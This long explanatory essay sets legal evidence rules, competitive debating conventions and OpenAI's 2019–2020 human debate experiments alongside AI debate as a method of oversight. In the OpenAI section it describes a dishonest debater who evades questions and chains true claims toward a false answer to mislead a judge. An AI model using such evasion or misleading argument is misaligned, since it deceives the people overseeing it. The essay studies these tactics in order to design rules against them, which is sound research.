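In a common-law trial, professional advocates argue before people who may know much less than they do. England, the United States and other countries whose legal systems descend from England's hold such trials. Tibetan monks debate in front of listeners with years of practice, but most jurors have little or no experience of judging arguments in court. Hans, in *Juries Judging Science*, lists research methods, statistics and probability estimates among the scientific evidence that jurors find hardest. Courts therefore have a judge decide which evidence the jury may hear, and the jury decide what happened.

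Suppose a 40-tonne lorry falls through a road bridge, and its owner sues the council for failing to put up a sign giving the 25-tonne limit. The council says there was a sign, and the jury has to decide whether there was.

### What the jury may hear

In US federal courts, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and relevant evidence is normally admissible. Most of evidence law consists of exceptions to this. The broadest is Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is "substantially" outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time or needless repetition.

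Suppose the owner's lawyer wants to show the jury photographs of the driver's injuries. The council accepts that the driver was hurt, so the photographs prove almost nothing about the sign, but they may make jurors want somebody to pay. The judge would probably exclude them. A photograph of an empty signpost would be admissible, however much it hurt the council's case. The word "substantially" also favours admission, because the jury still sees evidence that is only slightly more dangerous than useful.

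A textbook section, *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, distinguishes two purposes of the rule. Excluding prejudicial, confusing or misleading evidence protects the jury's reasoning, while excluding repetition and delay only saves the court's time. A federal judge can allow a second reason if it adds something, whereas giving one was always a fault in Nyāya debate.

More specific rules also apply. The owner generally can't argue that the council must have been careless this time because it was careless on other roads. The judge would also normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. If a neighbour testifies, "My sister told me there was no sign," the jury can't find out how well the sister saw the road, because she isn't there to answer questions. The owner would have to call the sister as a witness. The hearsay rule has many exceptions,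 including one for routine business records.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) gives a theoretical reason for withholding some true information from a jury that is trying to find the truth. A litigant chooses what to show, so the choice reflects what the litigant privately knows. If that private knowledge is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value, the evidence may mislead a jury that doesn't reason correctly about why the litigant chose to show it.

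Lawyers argue about admissibility where the jury can't hear them, ideally before the trial. If a witness blurts out something improper, the judge can tell jurors to disregard it, but they have already heard it. In a trial without a jury, the judge has to examine evidence to decide whether to exclude it, and must then ignore whatever was excluded when deciding the case.

### Oaths, penalties and disclosure

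Witnesses swear or affirm to tell the truth, and they can be imprisoned for perjury if they knowingly lie about something important. This gives them a reason to be honest even if nobody else in the room knows the facts. The threat of punishment does much less to deter answers that are true but misleading. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction. It held that a literally true answer isn't perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner should have pressed him.

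Advocates don't testify under oath, but their professional rules forbid them to lie to the court or offer evidence they know to be false. In most American jurisdictions, they must also reveal any binding legal authority that directly contradicts their case if the other side has missed it. If the council's lawyer knows of a higher court's ruling that councils must mark every weak bridge, she has to mention it, though she may argue that it doesn't apply. The judge could find the ruling in a law library anyway, so the duty mainly protects the court from deciding the case on a mistaken view of the law.

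Advocates have no equally broad duty to disclose facts. An advocate who knows of an unhelpful witness usually doesn't have to volunteer that person's evidence at trial. The American Bar Association's model rules make an exception for hearings at which only one side appears, where the advocate must tell the judge all the important facts, including the harmful ones, because no opponent is there to supply them. The same problem arises in consultancy, where a judge hears only one AI.

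Before trial, each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses. The owner could ask for the council's maintenance log, for example. Hausfeld's *Vetting experts in an adversarial system* explains that an expert hired to testify must provide a signed written report so the other side can prepare an answer. American prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to hand over important evidence that favours the defendant. These rules help the opponent as much as the court, because a party can't expose weaknesses in evidence it hasn't seen.

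### Cross-examination and the right to repair the damage

After a witness testifies for one side, the other side's lawyer may cross-examine them. Suppose the sister testifies that there was no sign. The council's lawyer gets her to admit that it was dark and that she was driving fast, which makes her testimony look weak. In redirect examination, the owner's lawyer asks whether she had seen the place at any other time, and she says she walks past it every morning.

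John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He also warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look false. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) quotes both remarks and uses a mathematical model to find out when cross-examination helps.

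In the model, a plaintiff and a defendant each spend effort looking for evidence. They can't forge evidence, but they can hide any that hurts their case. In the numerical example, a first piece of evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a second, conclusive piece. If the plaintiff produces only the first piece and the defendant produces nothing, the court has to consider whether the plaintiff is hiding the second. The defendant's lawyer then asks the questions most likely to make the plaintiff seem to be hiding it.

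| Procedure | Correct rulings | Honest plaintiffs discredited | Plaintiffs hiding evidence discredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 76.8% | – | – |
| Cross-examination only | 73.7% | 44.0% | 84.9% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 77.4% | 4.8% | 54.5% |

Cross-examination on its own exposes most of the plaintiffs who hide evidence, but it also discredits nearly half of the honest ones. This gives plaintiffs less reason to look for evidence. Defendants have less reason to look too, because they can rely on hostile questions instead. Redirect restores the credibility of most of the discredited honest plaintiffs, but also of some who hid evidence. Even with redirect, the court does only slightly better than with no questioning. When Fluet and Lanzi assumed that questioning tended to make witnesses look deceptive, cross-examination with redirect produced 76.0% correct rulings, fewer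 than no questioning. These figures depend on the numbers they chose and don't estimate how real courts perform, but they show that a right to cross-examine witnesses may need to come with a right to redirect.

Cross-examination works partly because of human limitations. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error*, argues that legal procedure relies on people's limited mental capacity to separate sincere from insincere testimony. People also write notes because they forget things, and those notes become evidence. An AI debater can reread the whole debate, so OpenAI's version of cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate.

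### The burden of proof

If a jury is still unsure after hearing all the evidence, the burden of proof determines which side should lose. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some civil claims require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to Pardo's *Second-Order Proof Rules*, these standards aim to reduce the number of errors and to share the risk of error fairly.

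The two aims can conflict. Suppose the evidence makes each of 100 defendants 70% likely to be guilty, and 70 of them are. Convicting them all would produce 30 wrong verdicts, and acquitting them all would produce 70. The criminal standard requires acquittal because the law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. That may be good policy, even though it produces more wrong verdicts.

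### Why rival advocates might reveal the truth

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) gives an economic argument for relying on biased parties. Suppose a builder knows whether a bridge can carry 10, 20, 30 or 40 tonnes. The builder wants a buyer to think the bridge is strong, and can hide test results but not forge them. If the bridge carries 40 tonnes, the builder will prove it, so a sceptical buyer who sees no such proof assumes it carries at most 30. That gives a builder whose bridge carries 30 tonnes a reason to prove it. The same reasoning applies at 20, so a buyer who sees no proof at all assumes 10. The buyer learns the truth from a single biased source by assuming the worst about whatever the builder leaves unproven.

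If the builder of a bridge that can carry up to 20 tonnes says only that it carries "at least 10 tonnes", a trusting buyer may guess 25. But suppose a rival also knows the truth and wants the buyer to think the bridge is weak. The rival will prove that it can carry no more than 20 tonnes, and the builder will prove that it can carry at least 20. Competition can thus protect a judge who believes whatever the two sides prove and never wonders what they are hiding. This works only if someone with the relevant evidence always gains by correcting the judge, and if the judge can recognise a real proof.

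Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares this kind of contest with an inquisitorial procedure, in which the person deciding the case also investigates it. In Shin's model, the contest does better even if the investigator is as well informed as the two parties are on average. As a simplified example, suppose a single document would prove whether there was a sign, and both answers are equally likely. The council has a 90% chance of finding the document and the owner has a 30% chance. Each will produce it only if it helps their own case. An investigating judge has a 60% chance of finding it, the average of the two.

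The investigating judge finds the document 60% of the time, guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases, and is therefore right 80% of the time. In the contest, the judge rules against the council if nobody produces the document, because the council would probably have found it. An owner who is right always wins, and a council that is right wins 90% of the time, so the judge is right in 95% of cases overall. The improvement comes from assigning the burden of proof to the better-informed side, so the judge has to know which side that is. If both sides had a 60% chance of finding the document, the judge in the contest would be right 80% of the time, no better than the investigating judge.

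Opposed advocates also bring the court an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. In the model in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), each advocate presents only the most favourable piece of evidence and the court takes the midpoint, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Suppose five engineers estimate the bridge's safe load at 22, 24, 25, 26 and 38 tonnes. The average is 27, but the midpoint of the two extremes is 30. Advocates may still do better if they have information that the investigator lacks, and Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither method was always more accurate.

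### Five reports and time for two

Courts can't hear everything, so it matters which arguments count as good replies. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the best rules for a listener who can hear only two arguments. In their example, adapted to the bridge, five engineers have each said whether it is safe, and the majority is right. Alice says it is safe and Bob says it isn't. Both know all five findings, but each can cite only real findings that support their own side. The five findings can combine in 32 ways, and the best rule is the one that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of them.

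If only Alice speaks and wins by citing any two reports, she wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two support her. Requiring both reports to come from numbers 1 to 3, or both from numbers 4 and 5, cuts the errors to four. If both debaters speak at once and cite one report each, the best possible rule makes five errors. The fewest errors, three, come from letting Alice cite one report and Bob reply under this rule:

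| Alice cites report | Bob wins only if he replies with report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose reports 1, 2 and 3 support Alice. She cites report 1, Bob can't answer with report 2 because it supports her, and she rightly wins. If only reports 1 and 3 support her, Bob can answer report 1 with report 2 and report 3 with report 4, so he rightly wins. The rule fails when only reports 1 and 2, or only reports 3 and 4, support Alice, because she wins with a minority. It also fails when only reports 1, 3 and 5 support her, because Bob can answer each of them and she loses with a majority.

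Under this rule, report 3 is a losing reply to report 1, although the two are equally good evidence. By citing report 3, Bob reveals that he couldn't cite report 2. Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people reason in a similar way. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better, in which the opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. About 69% thought Wednesday's report would make a better reply than Thursday's, though the two were equally informative. In another question, 78% of 62 students chose evidence about Brussels, rather than Mexico City, Manila or Cairo, as the best reply to evidence about Amsterdam. People may therefore be right to distrust a debater who answers evidence about one case with evidence about a distant one.

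Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a simpler procedure that never gives the wrong verdict. Alice names three reports that she says support her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them doesn't. If a majority of the reports support Alice, she can name three that do. Otherwise, at least one of the three she names doesn't support her, and Bob can point to it. The judge has to check only one report. This procedure works for the same reason as the prime-counting debate and has the same weakness, which is that Bob must know which of Alice's claims is false.

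### Experiments with opposed advocates

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that hearing two opposed advocates stops a judge from reaching a conclusion too soon. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this in 1972 with an invented case about a bar fight, in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes and criticises the experiment. College students heard 50 short statements of fact, half of them favouring the defendant. The researchers had led half the students to expect that the defendant was guilty. Some groups heard all the facts from one person, and others heard 25 from a prosecutor and 25 from a defence lawyer.

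Students without a prior expectation reached similar verdicts whether one person or opposing sides presented the facts. Those who expected guilt were significantly more likely to convict when one person presented everything. The opposed presentation therefore reduced the effect of their bias, but the case had no correct verdict to compare with theirs, and Damaska points out that the biased students may have been right. The students also received the facts ready-made, so they never had to decide whether a witness was reliable. The single presenter was a poor imitation of a European judge, who questions witnesses personally.

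*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports a second experiment, in which 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a similar case. The students used points to buy facts, then chose which to pass on to a judge. Half worked for a client, and their pay depended partly on the verdict. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of facts favouring a student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

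Lawyers working for a client searched harder only when the evidence was against them, although opposed lawyers are supposed to search harder in general. In those cases they bought about 25 to 28 facts on average, compared with 19 to 22 for students working for the court. Two opposed lawyers together gave the judge no more separate facts than two neutral ones did.

Opposed lawyers did change the balance of the facts, except when the evidence was evenly divided. When it was divided 25 to 75, two neutral lawyers gave the judge a division of about 25 to 75, but two opposed lawyers gave the judge about 36 to 64. This shift towards an even split partly corrects for bad luck if the lawyers happened to find an unrepresentative set of facts, but it makes a weak case look stronger than it is if the facts were representative.

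Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises their work. In each dispute, one party deserved to win and the other, "Mr. Wrong", had a hidden fact that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and a referee only listened. In the inquisitorial version, the referee investigated and the parties were only witnesses.

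The inquisitorial referees uncovered more and decided more accurately when only Mr. Wrong knew about the hidden fact, but the adversarial procedure did better on both counts when his opponent had a clue to what he was hiding. An opponent is apparently most useful when they know roughly where to look. Bob lacked that advantage with Alice's 4,000-step calculation, because he knew that she was wrong but not where.

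In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) also looked at disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's model implies that referees should then draw conclusions from the parties' silence, but the referees didn't. Those in the adversarial version more often just divided the money equally. According to Guerra and colleagues, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these disputes.

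The results for expert witnesses are also mixed. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two experts led them to tell the truth and helped jurors make better decisions. But UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* reports an experiment in which forensic experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate sexually violent offenders as more dangerous than did those who thought they were working for the defence. Competition may reduce deliberate lying without removing this unconscious partisanship.

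### Langbein's case against the lawyer-run trial

The legal historian John Langbein argued in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) that American courts are wrong to leave fact-finding to the parties' lawyers. In Germany, lawyers suggest witnesses and argue about the law, but the judge questions the witnesses and chooses any expert. German lawyers rarely speak to witnesses before the hearing. Langbein thought this system avoided two of the worst features of American practice, coaching witnesses and hiring partisan experts. He dismissed Wigmore's praise of cross-examination as an article of faith.

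In *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003), Langbein traced the problem to eighteenth-century England. Until the 1730s, people accused of serious crimes usually had no lawyer and answered their accusers in person. Judges then began to let defence lawyers cross-examine prosecution witnesses, partly because some lied to collect rewards. Lawyers gradually took over the trial, which left nobody responsible for finding the truth. Each side gained by hiding or distorting evidence that hurt its case, and the richer side could afford to do it better.

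Damaska explains how coaching can damage honest testimony. A witness who talks to a friendly lawyer may unconsciously fill gaps in memory with what the lawyer hopes to hear, and later sincerely remember it that way. Lawyers convince themselves too. Spamann (2024) found that within 40 minutes law students became biased towards the side they had been given, and that a simple intervention didn't remove the bias. On money, Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) found in *Expert Asymmetry* that defendants in securities cases have an advantage in experts, and cite this as a reason for courts to appoint more experts.

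Defenders of the adversarial trial reply that an investigating judge doesn't stay neutral for long. To question witnesses usefully, the judge has to read the file and form a theory of what happened. Damaska accepts that such a judge may be more receptive to evidence that fits the theory. A jury that only listens can keep an open mind for longer, and each party has a strong reason to challenge the other's claims. In 1988, Ronald Allen and colleagues criticised Langbein for comparing the two systems too generally, since it is hard to measure how accurate either is.

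The contrast between American and continental civil procedure is also less sharp than it sounds. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) argue that the two differ mainly in what the parties do before trial, how they obtain evidence, how involved the judge is and who examines witnesses, and think each might borrow from the other. Langbein's argument is strongest on coaching and partisan experts, where the harm is well documented. Neither he nor his critics had measurements showing whether German or American courts reach correct verdicts more often.

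### O'Keefe's proposal for AI debate

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, suggested that AI debate could borrow from evidence law. Trials resemble AI debate in that the stakes are high, the two sides disagree and a person decides. Courts have had a long time to learn which arguments mislead people, and have turned many of their conclusions into rules. O'Keefe's examples were the limits on character evidence, on out-of-court statements, and on using a witness's criminal record or religious beliefs to discredit them.

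He proposed applying such rules either by training AI debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator remove improper arguments before the judge saw them. The mediator would screen arguments for the judge as a trial judge does for a jury. For example, if Alice mentioned that Bob's model had been wrong about a different bridge, the mediator could delete the remark.

A separate mediator has a clear advantage over a warning to the judge, because the judge can't be swayed by an argument they never see. But some improper arguments are hard to recognise. Alice's statement that no lorry has ever fallen through the bridge is misleading only because the council has always banned lorries, and a mediator who didn't know about the ban would allow the statement. In court, the opposing lawyer would object and explain the problem. An AI mediator would need similar help from Bob, and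 would then have to decide whether his objection was sound. A debater might learn to exploit the mediator's errors instead of the judge's.

One early commentator thought the idea sensible but noted that evidence law is designed for deciding guilt and might not suit other questions. Another questioned whether its rules had evolved towards truth, since they may have changed to serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who changed them may have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions.

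O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated purpose and explains most of them. Courts admit almost anything relevant, and most exceptions make sense as protection against known errors in human reasoning. The legal system mostly pursues its other aims outside the evidence rules. Time limits on lawsuits, for instance, bring disputes to an end, and the criminal burden of proof protects the innocent. He accepted that a few evidence rules sacrifice truth, such as the one that keeps lawyer-client conversations private, but said courts interpret these narrowly.

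This answers the first half of the objection well, but not the second. Lawmakers who sincerely want the truth can still be mistaken about how jurors think, and a rule's survival doesn't prove that it works. *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence* (Allen, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) also disputes the usual view that the rules exist to make fact-finding as rational as possible. It argues that evidence law requires only minimal rationality and leaves accuracy to the contest between the parties, which works properly only if both sides have access to the evidence. If this is right, letting the honest debater see what the other side knows would matter more to AI debate than adding a mediator.

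## Competitive school and university debating

At school and university tournaments, two sides argue before a judge, and the tournament decides which side each team defends. The same team may support a proposal in one round and oppose it in the next. Each team's declared aim is to win. In US policy debate, where teams argue about what the government should do, an unanswered argument counts as conceded. This convention discourages evasion but also rewards debaters for making many weak arguments very fast.

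### Speeches and the written record

The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) is the rulebook of the largest organisation for school debating in the United States. In policy debate, two students form the affirmative team, which supports the statement under debate, and two form the negative team, which opposes it. They speak in this order:

| Speech | Minutes |
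|---|---|
| Affirmative constructive | 8 |
| Negative constructive | 8 |
| Affirmative constructive | 8 |
| Negative constructive | 8 |
| Negative rebuttal | 5 |
| Affirmative rebuttal | 5 |
| Negative rebuttal | 5 |
| Affirmative rebuttal | 5 |

After each constructive speech, the other team questions the speaker for three minutes. Each team speaks for 26 minutes in total, but the negative gives two speeches in a row, so the affirmative then has five minutes to answer up to thirteen minutes of argument.

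Teams present their arguments in the constructive speeches and develop them in the rebuttals. The *Competition Events Guide* (2012), which the same association published under its former name, the National Forensic League, tells judges to disregard new arguments in rebuttals. Debaters may still add evidence for earlier points and answer their opponents.

Judges and debaters take notes on a "flow", a sheet with a column for each speech, so that they can follow an argument from left to right. NFHS's *Judging Policy Debate*, a set of training slides for high school judges, recommends a separate sheet for each argument. In a debate about replacing weak road bridges, part of the flow might look like this:

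| Negative constructive | Affirmative constructive | Negative rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing bridges will raise taxes | An existing fund will pay for it | The fund is empty |
| Roadworks will delay ambulances | | They conceded the delays, which will cost lives |

The affirmative has "dropped" the argument about ambulances. The *General Debate Judge Guide* tells tournament judges to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it, because correcting it was the other team's job. The association's rules for policy debate don't mention this convention, so it depends on judges' habits. The affirmative can still win if the judge thinks collapsing bridges would kill more people than delayed ambulances.

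The convention would have helped Bob when Alice evaded his question about the eastern pier. A judge with a flow would have seen that she had not answered it and given Bob the point, even without knowing anything about bridges.

### How the convention rewards speed

Glen Frappier, who directs debate at Gonzaga University, estimates in The Spokesman-Review's *Meet the fast-talking students visiting Spokane from across the nation* that college debaters speak at about 350 words a minute. He traces this speed to the 1970s, when debaters realised that talking faster let them say more. The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020) cites an earlier complaint about debaters' speed, in a 1918 article by Chas F. Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota.

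Suppose an argument takes ten seconds to make and twenty to answer, since the answer has to explain what is wrong with it. The debate might then go like this:

1. The negative team makes 48 arguments in its first eight-minute speech.
2. The affirmative team has eight minutes to reply, so it answers 24 of them.
3. The negative abandons those 24, however badly they failed, and spends its later speeches on a few of the others.
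4. The judge treats the unanswered arguments as conceded and considers only how much they matter.

None of the 48 arguments had to be good. If the negative had instead spent a minute on each of eight arguments, the affirmative could have spent a minute answering each.

More generally, if an argument takes *a* seconds to make and a longer time, *b* seconds, to answer, equal speaking time leaves this share unanswered:

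1 − a/b

With *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, the share of arguments left unanswered is one half, whether the speeches last two minutes or twenty, and even if both teams talk twice as fast. But if only the negative doubles its speed, it makes 96 arguments and 72 go unanswered. If only the affirmative doubles its speed, it can answer all 48. Each team therefore has a reason to speed up whatever the other does, and if both do, neither gains an advantage. A limit on words, like the length limits used in AI training, would remove the benefit of talking fast but still leave half the arguments unanswered.

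Good debaters limit the damage by answering several similar arguments together or ignoring the trivial ones. It is riskier to ignore a weak argument about a catastrophe, because even a small chance of disaster may seem to outweigh everything else. The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020) reprints a scene from Ben Lerner's novel *The Topeka School* in which a student reads evidence at 340 words a minute to argue that his opponents' plan will overburden the family courts, setting off a catastrophic chain of events.

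Frappier defends fast debate as training. Students learn to absorb information and respond quickly, and he says ordinary public speaking then feels like "taking off the ankle weights". These benefits are a reason to let students practise fast debate, but they don't make its verdicts more reliable.

Speed has also weakened the written record. Debaters often share the text they plan to read. According to Truf, a debate coach, judges began following these documents when online debates had poor sound during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many continued after students returned to the classroom. A debater may now "drop" (fail to answer) an argument that nobody could hear, because the judge has read it. Some debaters protect themselves by answering the whole document, including arguments the speaker never read out. Others leave important arguments out of the document and say them aloud, hoping that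 an opponent who is reading will miss them.

Truf compares the problem to a private conversation between a judge and one side's lawyer, which courts forbid. He proposes that judges announce in advance whether they read along. Debaters would then know when they could safely ignore what they couldn't hear, and unclear speakers would have to slow down or lose.

### Judges who bring no outside knowledge

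Many judges try to be a blank slate, or tabula rasa. They set aside what they know and believe about the subject and choose between the arguments they hear. NFHS lists this as one of several acceptable standards. Under another, the judge compares policies as a lawmaker would.

Under the 2012 guide, policy judges were not to reject an argument as fallacious unless the other team had exposed the fallacy. The exception was the closing affirmative speech, when the negative could no longer reply.

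One argument for the blank slate is that it is fairer to students, who don't choose their side and can't answer an objection the judge keeps to themselves. A judge who rejects whatever seems plainly false will also sometimes reject a surprising truth, and the debater who defended it will have had no chance to explain.

Judges' political opinions are another worry. In The Free Press' *At High School Debates, Debate Is No Longer Allowed*, James Fishback, a former debater and coach, quotes statements that judges post online about how they decide rounds. One judge refused to ever vote for an argument that capitalism is good. Another promised to stop the round and give a loss to anyone who described an immigrant as "illegal". The National Speech & Debate Association replied that it trains judges to decide the round "as it is debated, not based on their personal beliefs". Fishback, who founded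 a rival league, quotes only a handful of the 47,000 statements on the association's website, so his examples don't show how common such judges are.

Bryce Piotrowski, another coach, argues the opposite in the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*. He imagines a team that claims, without evidence, that data centres will use so much water that they will cause extinction, and opponents who never answer the claim. Few judges would want to vote for this argument, and fewer still would accept the shorter version, "Data centers → extinction!" Every judge therefore rejects some arguments as too poor to count, and Piotrowski thinks they should do so openly.

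Piotrowski's main example is a speech from a major 2026 tournament, in which a debater argued that an American withdrawal from NATO would lead to war with Russia. One supposed step in the argument was just "Increased artillery 17-fold", with no explanation of why this made war likely. He complains that judges fill such gaps from their own knowledge or from parts of the evidence that nobody read aloud, which helps one side even though the judges claim to be neutral.

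He proposes that an argument should count only if it includes a claim, a reason and an explanation of why it matters. The judge must be able to explain it back to the debaters without adding any reasoning. If a team supplies the missing reason only in a late speech, the judge should treat it as a new argument.

This is a good compromise, because judges can often notice a missing reason without being experts. It would also change the calculation above. If a complete argument took twenty seconds to make, the negative would have time for only 24 arguments, and the affirmative could answer them all. But the test wouldn't exclude a false argument with a plausible reason, and judges would still disagree about how much explanation is enough.

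A blank-slate judge may also have to let the debaters argue about what should count as winning. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News for 2025* (2025) describes a college final in which Kansas proposed a tax on carbon emissions from the lifestyles of the wealthiest Americans. Binghamton argued that Kansas's way of debating, which relied on empirical evidence and policy analysis, taught no skills useful outside debate and ignored the marginalisation of Black people. Binghamton won by three votes to two. This freedom lets debaters challenge a bad standard, but the judges may then reach a verdict without deciding whether the policy is good.

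College teams also influence who judges them. For the later elimination rounds, the rules of the National Debate Tournament (2022) let each team rank the judges and exclude at least the bottom 20. Both teams' preferences count, so neither can choose a friendly judge on its own. But a judge who refuses to reward a popular tactic risks a low ranking from every team that uses it.

### Penalties for misused evidence

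Blank-slate judges still enforce rules about evidence. Debaters rely heavily on quoted passages, which they call cards, and must show the source to an opponent or judge who asks. The National Speech & Debate Association sets these penalties:

| Violation | What the debater does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Adds or deletes words in a way that significantly alters the author's conclusion, such as removing "not" | Loss and disqualification from the tournament |
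| Non-existent evidence | Fails to produce the source, or produces one that doesn't contain the evidence | Loss and usually disqualification |
| Clipping | Claims to have read a whole marked passage but skips parts of it | Loss and no points for speaking |
| Straw argument | Presents a view that the author mentioned only to criticise as the author's own | Loss and no points for speaking |
| Ellipsis | Replaces part of the original text with dots | Loss and no points for speaking |

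A debater who produces the missing source within 20 minutes after the round may avoid disqualification, but the loss stands. Debaters can skip words when they read a card aloud, as long as the opponent can inspect the full text and the parts they read are clearly marked. They are responsible for a card's accuracy even if somebody else prepared it. They can't use private letters or messages from an author, partly because the other team would struggle to check them.

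During the debate, a team can formally accuse its opponents of distortion, using non-existent evidence or clipping. The judge then stops the round and examines the evidence. The accused team loses if the accusation is correct; otherwise the accuser loses. If two teams accuse each other and both are right, both lose. Debaters can also question the quality of evidence as part of their ordinary arguments, without staking the round on it.

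Like the Nyāya rule against censuring what is faultless, this discourages spurious objections, but it deters likely winners more than likely losers. Because the accusation decides the round, a team with an 80% chance of winning the debate should accuse only if it is more than 80% sure the judge will agree, whereas a team with a 10% chance needs to be only more than 10% sure.

The 2012 guide had milder penalties. A team that falsified evidence lost the point, and received a further penalty if it had obviously done so deliberately. A team also forfeited an argument if it deliberately misrepresented what its opponents had said. The National Debate Tournament's evidence rules also bear on fast delivery, because they count deliberately unclear reading as misrepresentation if the debater hopes to gain by hiding which words they have read.

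These rules work well because a judge can compare a quotation with its source without knowing the subject. For the same reason, they don't catch a debater who accurately quotes a bad study. The opponent has to spend time explaining what is wrong with the study.

### Slower formats and lay judges

Some formats directly discourage fast speaking. One is a college version of Lincoln-Douglas debate, which is one-on-one. The University of Lynchburg's *Competitive Tournament Events* encourages judges to warn anyone who speaks too fast. A debater who ignores the warning should lose, even if they would otherwise have won. If both debaters ignore it, the judge may give both a loss.

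Other rules reduce the reward for making many arguments. The 2012 guide told Lincoln-Douglas judges to prefer quality to quantity and not to decide a debate on "insignificant dropped arguments". According to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*, judges in the World Schools and British Parliamentary formats don't automatically treat an unanswered argument as conceded. The team that made it has to explain its importance and return to it later. This gives judges more discretion and lets debaters safely ignore trivial points.

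Public Forum debate has shorter speeches and aims at what the 2012 guide calls the "citizen judge", someone with no special training. Fishback's league, Incubate Debate, goes further by recruiting judges such as elected officials, business executives and members of the armed forces. An untrained judge is unlikely to reward a speech they can't follow, but may know too little to spot a bad argument delivered clearly.

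The evidence about these reforms comes mostly from coaches' observations, which suggest that new formats don't stay slow on their own. High school Lincoln-Douglas debate began in 1979 with brief guidelines such as "speak clearly", but its early judges often came from policy debate and were used to fast speech. Piotrowski reports that Public Forum judges now expect to have to follow fast speech, and often accept sentence fragments as arguments. He also thinks that the format's evidence has improved and that its debaters are more skilled than those of ten years ago. He attributes both the improvements and the decline to debaters copying whatever wins.

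## OpenAI's debates between people, 2019–2020

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI tried to write debate rules that would let people who know little physics judge arguments about physics. The debaters were people standing in for future AI systems. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer in whatever way the rules allowed. When the dishonest side kept winning, the team looked for a rule that would have stopped it.

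Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles. A typical one asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted puzzles that the debaters understood thoroughly but attentive judges often got wrong. A question about Slinky spring toys proved unsuitable. Videos showed what the spring did, but apparently nobody could explain why, so the honest debater had no argument to make.

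Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes spent on the debate. They had first planned to check only whether judges did better with a debate than with a single explanation. They raised the target because AI debate needs honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, and a small improvement wouldn't show that.

### Free debate

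In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. Online crowd workers judged the debates, often in a hurry. The team then brought in better judges who could talk to the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Evasion was a large part of the trouble. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges found it hard to remember which questions still needed an answer. The dishonest debater could also choose how to break the problem down and then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer, which left the honest debater criticising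 someone else's description of the problem.

More careful judges would not have been enough. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes imagined listening to two physicists who each accuse the other of a mistake. A listener who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can. The team therefore looked for rules that would use the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake was.

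### One disputed point at a time

The new rules divided a debate into rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It has two to four claims and fits, together with the statement it supports, into 250 characters.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again in 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
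4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The debate ends when nobody is challenging an objection or the rounds run out. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

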